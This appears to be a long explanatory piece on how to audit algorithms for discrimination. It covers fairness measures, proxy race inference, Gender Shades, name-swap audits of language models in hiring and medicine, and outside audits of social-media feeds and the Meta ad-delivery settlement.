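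Real audits can tolerate small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that nearly satisfied several conflicting measures at once. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this tends to be easier with more accurate models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a provider can also equalise error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. Two people with the same score may then get different labels because of their group, which many people would also call unfair.

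Auditors can often choose a measure by considering how the score is used, but not from the mathematics alone. Suppose a court gives 12 months to everyone labelled higher risk and 2 months to everyone else. Chouldechova's analysis implies that the average extra sentence for black non-reoffenders, compared with white ones, is the 10-month difference multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is about two months. An auditor concerned with undeserved punishment should therefore look at false positives, while a judge who wants to know what a score of 7 means needs calibration. Once someone has collected the outcomes, reporting both takes little extra work.

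### When the target itself is wrong

Calibration and error rates are both measured against the recorded outcome, as if it were the truth. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where this would have misled an auditor. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

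The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. Patients had reported their own race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, so the researchers compared how sick black and white patients were at the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8.

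They then simulated a selection without this difference. Starting at the cut-off, they replaced the healthier white patients just above it with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test against the algorithm's own target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the scores were well calibrated for cost. But black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of barriers to getting care. Predicting spending more accurately therefore reproduced this gap more closely.

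To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the black share, a smaller effect than in the simulation, which was designed to remove the health gap. The algorithm's maker repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost cut the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

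COMPAS may have a similar weakness, because jail bookings depend partly on whom the police watch. In hiring, a model may learn from supervisors' biased ratings. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a related 2026 result, in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from hiring experiments still showed a disparity of about 10%. An auditor should therefore look for a second measure of the goal the system is supposed to serve, ideally one that the provider did not use in training.

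### Who belongs to which group

An auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Self-reports are usually the best source. ProPublica had to rely on the sheriff's classifications, and many organisations have no record at all. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, even though the law forbids them to discriminate by race.

When data on race is missing, regulators and companies often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. Suppose, with only two groups, that 60% of people with a certain surname are black and 40% are white. One of them lives in a district that contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The method multiplies 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 4, giving 0.6 and 1.6, so the probability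 that this person is black is 0.6/2.2, or 27%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that adds first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They gave each voter the most probable label. About 86% of the voters labelled white had reported being white, but the method also labelled almost a third of self-reported black voters as white.

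Errors in group labels shrink the estimated gap if they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, and a fifth of the people under each label belong to the other group. The measured rates become 48% and 42%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10.

But the errors often depend on the outcome, and the measured gap may then be larger than the true one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves them all. The poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender rejects them all. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would find rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

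Both effects appeared in North Carolina, where Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for black voters than for white voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 more using inferred race. For Hispanic voters, inference reduced the difference from $3.55 to $3.32. An auditor therefore can't assume that inferred race understates the gap.

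Chen and colleagues suggest counting each person fractionally, for instance as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. In their example, this recovers the correct gap of 40 points. This is accurate when a lender treats neighbours of different races alike, but it understates the gap when the lender favours the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, which may be the very behaviour an auditor is looking for. On about 17 million real mortgage applications, fixed labels overstated the racial gaps and fractional counting understated them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that inferred membership alone generally can't determine the true disparity, so an audit that relies on it should report a range.

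Practice varies on whether to use the probabilities directly or assign each person to a group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that keeps the probabilities, because forcing people into categories adds error. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta assigned people to groups using a 50% probability threshold when measuring racial differences in who sees adverts. It warns that ignoring the errors may lead to underestimates. When labels are missing for some people, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends publishing each group's results as well as the overall gap. The group results can show whether a gap shrank because the system got worse for everyone.

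Even with perfect labels, an audit can miss disparities if it examines one attribute at a time. Suppose a hiring tool considers 100 people in each of four groups and selects 60 white women, 60 black men, 40 white men and 40 black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, for women, for black applicants and for white applicants, so separate audits of sex and race would find no disparity. Yet the tool selects black women at two-thirds the rate of black men. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes auditing the largest disparity across all the groups and reporting which group it favours. But six racial categories, two sexes and five age bands make 60 groups, some of them probably very small. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their racial categories prevented them from studying combined identities.

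### Whose goal the audit accepts

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) object that an audit usually begins after an institution has chosen what its system is for. The auditor then checks whether the system pursues that goal evenly, and the public may take a good result as approval of the goal. They call this "bias laundering". A welfare agency could pass an audit with equal error rates while using the system to run a needlessly punitive policy. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

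The health study partly answers this objection. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead of accepting cost as the goal, because the programme's stated purpose was to help patients with complex needs. Their measurements exposed the wrong target. Any auditor who is free to choose the tests can do the same. Waiting for everyone to agree on the goal before measuring anything would also have left those patients without evidence.

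That answer works only when an institution has a defensible purpose and its system departs from it. If the purpose is in dispute, an auditor can't settle the matter with error rates, and Ragnedda and Ruiu are right that someone else has to. Chouldechova makes a compatible point when she calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An auditor who finds equal error rates in a system for stopping welfare payments should at least state who chose the outcome and what alternatives they considered, so that the agency can't quote the result as a defence of the policy.

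## Experiments with matched and chosen inputs

An auditor needs only black-box access to experiment on a system, and can submit inputs without waiting for real applicants or patients. The inputs used to judge the system are called the audit set. There are two main designs. With a labelled test set, the auditor collects real examples from each group, records the right answer for each one, and compares the system's error rates across groups. In a matched-input test, the auditor submits inputs that are identical except for a signal of a protected attribute, such as a name, and compares the outputs.

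A matched-input test compares a system's outputs on inputs that differ in only one signal, which isolates that signal's effect, as in the résumé experiments on employers. Unlike a labelled test set, it does not need right answers, so it is useful in hiring, where nobody knows which of 500 applicants deserved an interview. It cannot show the effect of signals the auditor did not vary.

### Gender Shades

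In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold services that classified the face in a photograph as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit with a labelled test set, began by examining two collections of faces that researchers used to test such software. It found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin, so a service could score well on either collection and still fail badly on dark-skinned women.

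They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. The table gives the share of faces each service misclassified.

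| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Each company could have advertised an overall accuracy between about 88% and 94%. Even a breakdown by sex would have hidden much of the problem, because Microsoft's error rate for all women was 10.7%, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

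Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether the photographs themselves explained the pattern, since the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, and no other subgroup's exceeded 5.7%, so differences between the parliaments' photographers can't account for most of the gap. Skin colour itself may still not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru note that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the companies' training data. An auditor could try to separate these explanations by altering only the skin colour in otherwise identical images.

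### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

All three named companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served subgroups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

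The comparison supports the view that publicly naming the companies sped up the repairs. The timing fits, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. But the comparison can't show how large the effect was, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The auditors also hadn't chosen at random which companies to name.

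The new scores also do not prove that the services improved equally on other faces. The researchers kept the portraits private, but they described the set well enough that a company could have rebuilt it from parliamentary websites and tuned its software to it. Progress on this task is also weak evidence of progress on other tasks. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

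When IBM repeated the test itself, it found an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the re-audit. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. A developer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to the auditors'.

### From employers to language models

The matched-input test comes from résumé experiments on employers. In the most influential one, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago résumés with names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively black names, whose callback rate was 6.5%. The gap was about 3.2 percentage points.

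An employer who receives the same résumé twice under different names will probably notice, so researchers running field experiments vary the résumés and compare averages. A language model queried in separate sessions has no memory of the earlier résumé, so an auditor can directly compare its answers to two résumés that differ only in name, and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the method to real applications. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They transcribed the interviews and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Besides swapping names, they changed titles and pronouns and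 removed mentions of spouses and ethnic background. They also replaced each applicant's college with one drawn at random from three similar Texas universities, because the original might have signalled race or sex.

Eight models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Selection rates in the original applications could not have shown this, because they also reflect qualifications. GPT-3.5 selected black applicants more often than white ones when Gaebler and colleagues counted only a rating of 5 as success, but less often when they counted 4 or above.

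### Running the test

For their audit, Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level job postings from US companies and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names, which came from the lists used in the field experiments. This gave 24,024 black-white pairs for each of 14 models.

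Each name group has to appear equally often with strong and weak résumés. One of the side experiments in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lacked this balance, and black names seemed to lower applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The schedule had attached black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for those with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on shared applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

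The auditor also needs several names for each group, because one name may have an effect of its own. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that one model, Gemma 3 12B, rated white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Most of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. The average difference was 0.133 points out of 10 when the comparison used Greg Baker and 0.010 when it used Todd Walsh. If the test had included only Greg Baker, the effect of his name would have looked like a difference between groups.

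Auditors can also check whether the model associates the names with the intended groups. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each candidate's race and sex, and the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. Without such a check, an auditor might conclude that a model treats groups equally when it has failed to recognise them from the names.

Next the auditor fixes the wording of the prompt. Gao and colleagues told every model that it was an HR manager screening an application, gave it the posting and the candidate, and asked for a single word, "yes" or "no". They also set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to zero. This reduces random variation but doesn't always remove it, so the auditor should send some prompts more than once.

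When Young and Matthews repeated exactly the same prompt with a new random seed, Gemma 3 12B's decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid changed in 17.9% of the pairs of answers. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex as well as the seed, the decision changed in 19.3% of pairs. An auditor who reported only that changing the patient's identity changed 19.3% of decisions would mostly be reporting random variation.

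The last step is to calculate the gap. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the white-named candidate gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the black-named candidate does. Then:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

95% confidence interval ≈ gap ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample to another. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true gap. For GPT-3.5, Gao and colleagues found b = 953 and c = 443, which gives a gap of 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of white names. The standard error is about 0.16 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gao and colleagues obtained the same interval by repeatedly resampling the postings, which accounts for four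 pairs sharing each posting. The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the size of gap that matters.

Audits should always report the gap between groups together with the overall rate of favourable answers. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's gap in percentage points exceeds the one in a large field experiment on US companies. But GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for about 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio was roughly 0.98. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called back so few people that their ratio was about 0.67, a far larger bias in relative terms.

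### What recent audits found

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. Only GPT-3.5, from 2023, clearly favoured white names, while seven models clearly favoured black names. Two more favoured black names by margins too small to remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models, and four showed no clear gap. In the selection below, a plus sign means the model favoured white names.

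| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
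| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Names can affect individual outcomes even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but these split nearly evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. Some of the differences may be noise, which the audit didn't measure separately. If the rest are real, a claim that names never matter would be false for this model, even though it meets a claim of equal rates.

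Vohra and Ravikiran checked an earlier finding that models assessing requests for charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this reversal were general, the result of a fairness audit would depend on the format of the question. Vohra and Ravikiran wrote down their main test before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests to five models. Most of these concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and the models had to rate candidates, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time.

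The reversal did not appear. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons across four groups, three fields and three formats. About two of these would look significant by chance if no bias existed, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none of the comparisons met.

Such a result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias, so the researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. After collecting extra hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for black names as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they could not rule out one of that size in the lending or triage rankings. The hiring ratings also suggest a small advantage for black names, of 0.047 points out of 5, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Most of the newer models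 in Gao and colleagues' audit showed a difference in the same direction, so the two audits conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

Models ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 places higher on average. This effect was roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same scale, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish which is larger. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first would have mistaken the effect of position for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this error by rotating the names through every position.

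In medicine, models may copy human doctors, who treat minority patients' pain less fully than white patients' pain. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on 56 written cases, stating the patient's race and sex in some prompts and only implying them through a name in others. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction, and all six favoured black patients.

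The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, the data ruled out differences in ratings larger than about a quarter of a point out of 10. For the decision to offer an opioid, the data did not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in some comparisons, which would matter a great deal to patients. The choice of model and settings made a much bigger difference. On the same cases, the proportion of answers recommending the high dose for a white man ranged from 6% to 93%.

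### Why audits disagree

GPT-3.5 favoured black and female candidates in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, but white and male candidates in Gao and colleagues'. Gaebler's team had the model rate teachers from long applications, while Gao's team asked it for a yes-or-no decision on short profiles for entry-level jobs. The teams may also have tested different versions of the model. The conflicting results weaken Gao and colleagues' suggestion that models reversed direction between generations, because GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023.

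Whether an audit finds bias against men or against women can also depend on what the auditor asks the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave several older models the same résumés under men's and women's names. The models were generally more likely to hire the women and rated them as better qualified, but most suggested lower pay for the women.

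Auditors also differ in what they change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries. Every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by about 1% to 3%. But these versions also had stereotypically male descriptions, such as "decisive" where the women's had "empathetic". For 300 of the résumés, the researchers therefore combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and prompt tested. The male names, titles and pronouns detectably raised it in four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The original comparison therefore measures how models treat men and women whose résumés follow the stereotypes, rather than how they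 treat otherwise identical men and women.

Different cues for the same demographic group can produce different audit results. Young and Matthews cite *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which compared such cues over 14.8 million prompts and found that their effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped. An auditor who states a patient's race may therefore get a different result from one who implies it with a name.

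Rewording the instructions has often made little difference. Gaebler and colleagues tried four rewritten prompts with GPT-3.5, plus one that told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and found the same pattern each time. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from rewording either. Changing the surrounding material has had more effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the job advert instead of the candidate. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered six small models' scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered their scores for non-white candidates. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the hiring company. Interview rates then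 differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. An auditor should therefore use the adverts and background text that the deployer gives the model.

Some tests cannot reveal a bias even if the model has one. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models always tied four candidates whose applications were otherwise identical, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby, so the researchers had to give them different qualifications. Their hiring test also used only 12 basic profiles. If most of these were clearly strong or clearly weak, a name would rarely have changed a yes-or-no decision, which may be one reason they found a smaller gap for several models than Gao and colleagues did.

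### From a name to a hiring tool

Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, does not interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because the names may also suggest that the applicant is an immigrant. An auditor can reduce this ambiguity by using names associated with different social classes within each group. The ambiguity hardly matters when testing a claim that names don't affect scores, since any consistent effect refutes the claim, but it matters more when the auditor says which kind of discrimination took place.

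Conversely, an application can reveal identity without a name. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from their applications, but a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately, perhaps from jobs or turns of phrase. Hiding the names also had little effect on selection rates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural markers. The models tended to rank eight groups in a similar order. Agreement between the models was 0.73 (1 is complete agreement) when they compared candidates directly without giving reasons, and 0.42 when they scored candidates and gave reasons.

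A hiring tool that deletes every name would pass a name-swapping test perfectly, but it could still give women lower scores because of the wording of their résumés. The auditor can vary other signals too, but will never think of all of them, so the audit also needs the selection rates of real applicants.

Most of these experiments tested a model on its own, using a prompt the researchers had written. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas district didn't use algorithms to assess applicants. A commercial product has more parts. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes a typical arrangement. Software extracts skills and experience from the résumé, converts them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, ranks candidates by similarity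 to the job description, and passes the top few to a recruiter.

Each stage of a hiring product can add or remove bias. For example, a file reader can add bias by garbling some résumés, while a first stage that discards names prevents a later model from reacting to them. The shortlist also changes the size of the effect, because a small difference in scores doesn't change the outcome for most candidates but can exclude someone who would otherwise be just above the cut-off. To test a claim about a hiring product, the auditor should submit the matched résumés to the product itself, in the employer's configuration, and record both the scores and who reaches the shortlist.

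## Observing live platforms from outside

An auditor can send a hiring model the same résumé a thousand times, each time in a fresh session. Tests on a social network are harder to repeat because the platform records what a person watches and skips, and the available posts and adverts change between visits.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised feed as depending on an account's signals, such as its stated age, and on its history of posts seen and actions taken. Each recommendation influences what the user does, which influences the next recommendation. Because the input includes this whole history, no auditor could test every possible input.

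What a user sees also depends on factors outside the account. Recommendations vary with location, time and other users' clicks. An auction decides which advert a person sees, so the result depends on who else is bidding at that moment. Platforms also experiment on their users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on about two million Twitter users in which the company randomly gave some of them a chronological feed. An outsider comparing one man's feed with one woman's would not know whether the two were in different groups of such an experiment.

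### Scraping, sock puppets and donated data

Scraping is the simplest way to collect evidence. A program loads a platform's pages and saves what appears. The auditor can fix the search term, the time and the apparent location, and can repeat the process with little effort. But a scraper without an account collects only what the platform shows logged-out visitors, which may be unlike any regular user's feed.

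Public archives have gaps as well. TikTok's commercial content library lists influencers' paid promotions only if the influencers label them. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers marked promotions only with a hashtag or discount code, so those videos were missing from the library.

A sock puppet is an artificial account that an auditor runs to record what a platform shows it. The auditor usually creates several accounts that differ in one respect, builds their histories by searching, watching and following, and then saves their feeds over the same period. Unlike scraping, this method lets the auditor control each account's history, but it doesn't reproduce a real person's friends, mixed interests or years of activity. Platforms' terms of service generally forbid such accounts,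 and platforms try to detect and suspend them.

Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, used sock puppets to test whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian-language videos, as some parents there fear. Some accounts watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons, and others were new. Research assistants in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos that YouTube offered. Accounts that had watched the cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts. Results were similar in Bishkek and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. A parent looking at one child's screen could not have discovered this, because the child's own choices would have affected the recommendations.

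In data donation, real users volunteer to share what a platform showed them. Their histories are genuine, so this is the most realistic of the three methods. But the auditor can't control those histories, and volunteers may differ from other users. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed feeds that other researchers had collected from 806 US Twitter users in February 2023, about 77% of whom leaned left. The data included each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same moment, so the two could be compared for the same person. To correct the political imbalance, Efstratiou's team matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

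Right-leaning accounts gained more exposure from the algorithm than left-leaning accounts, whatever the user's politics. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner. The algorithm may therefore have favoured agitating posts and accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted, rather than right-wing politics as such. The evidence is correlational, so the cause remains uncertain.

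### Adverts as test inputs

Auditors can also study a large platform by buying adverts on it, since anyone can buy one and receive a report on who saw it. The advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform decides which of those people see the advert. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the platform's part in this by running different adverts on Facebook with identical targeting.

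Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and built audiences with white voters from some areas and black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. For housing adverts they also used a second audience with the areas swapped, in case people in one city had different tastes in housing.

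Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five images for each, and targeted every advert at the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% black. Across their housing adverts, the black share of the audience reached ranged from about 51% to 72%.

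Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the job adverts were competing for the same people at the same moment. But competition can affect who sees an advert when budgets differ. When the researchers ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest.

To test whether Facebook was responding to early clicks, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank square. Adverts with hidden male images still reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for hidden female images. Viewers could not have reacted to the difference, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

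Ali and colleagues called their result "skew" and did not claim that all of it was discrimination. Facebook could have replied that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed that reply by advertising pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications, at employers with different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If a platform considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should have reached the same proportion of women.

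The researchers ran each pair on three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn. They compared the proportions of women, s₁ and s₂, using this formula, in which n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions (times the platform showed each advert) and s is the proportion for both adverts together:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s × (1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In one LinkedIn run, women received 233 of 474 impressions for Domino's (49%) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54%), counting only impressions for which the researchers could infer the viewer's sex. The Z-statistic for the difference between these shares is about −1.6. It would have to be above 1.96 or below −1.96 to count as statistically significant, so chance could explain the difference.

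On Facebook, all nine comparisons were significant, and each advert's audience was skewed in the same direction as the workforce. On LinkedIn, only one comparison was significant, and only barely. Nine independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time even if the platform treated the adverts identically. The LinkedIn result still doesn't prove equal treatment, because some adverts there had only 350 to 520 impressions, and LinkedIn hid the location of between 31% and 44% of recipients in one set of runs.

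Facebook might also have blamed the gaps on the advertiser for asking it to find likely applicants. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook tests with a setting that asks only for the widest possible audience. The gaps shrank, but for each kind of job they remained statistically significant in at least two of the three runs. The tests don't show why the platform skewed the adverts. Women may have been more likely to click on the jeweller's advert, for example, though that might not be a lawful reason to show it to more women.

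### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, alleging that its system for delivering housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other protected attributes. The two sides settled at once. According to the department's summary of the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to develop what it called the Variance Reduction System.

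The system compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it. An advert's eligible audience consists of recent users who fit the advertiser's targeting. Meta calculates each group's share of all the adverts this audience saw in the past 30 days, and its share of the impressions for the advert in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

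Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of an advert's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of all the impressions from women to men to remove it. Meta shifts impressions through the auction, where an advert's chance of winning depends on its bid, the estimated likelihood that the viewer will act on it, and its quality. When a group is seeing too little of an advert, the system can raise the bid for viewers likely to belong to that group.

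In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for Meta to meet by the end of that year. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. The consultancy Guidehouse was to verify Meta's compliance. Guidehouse stated in its first report that Meta had proposed it with the Justice Department's consent. Meta also paid the firm. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated the variances from figures Meta supplied. In its second report, it confirmed that Meta had complied from May to August 2023.

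The agreement obliged Meta to provide any information needed for verification, but according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the reviewer, Guidehouse, had no privileged access to internal data and ran no test adverts. Guidehouse could therefore check Meta's arithmetic but was unlikely to detect errors in the underlying figures.
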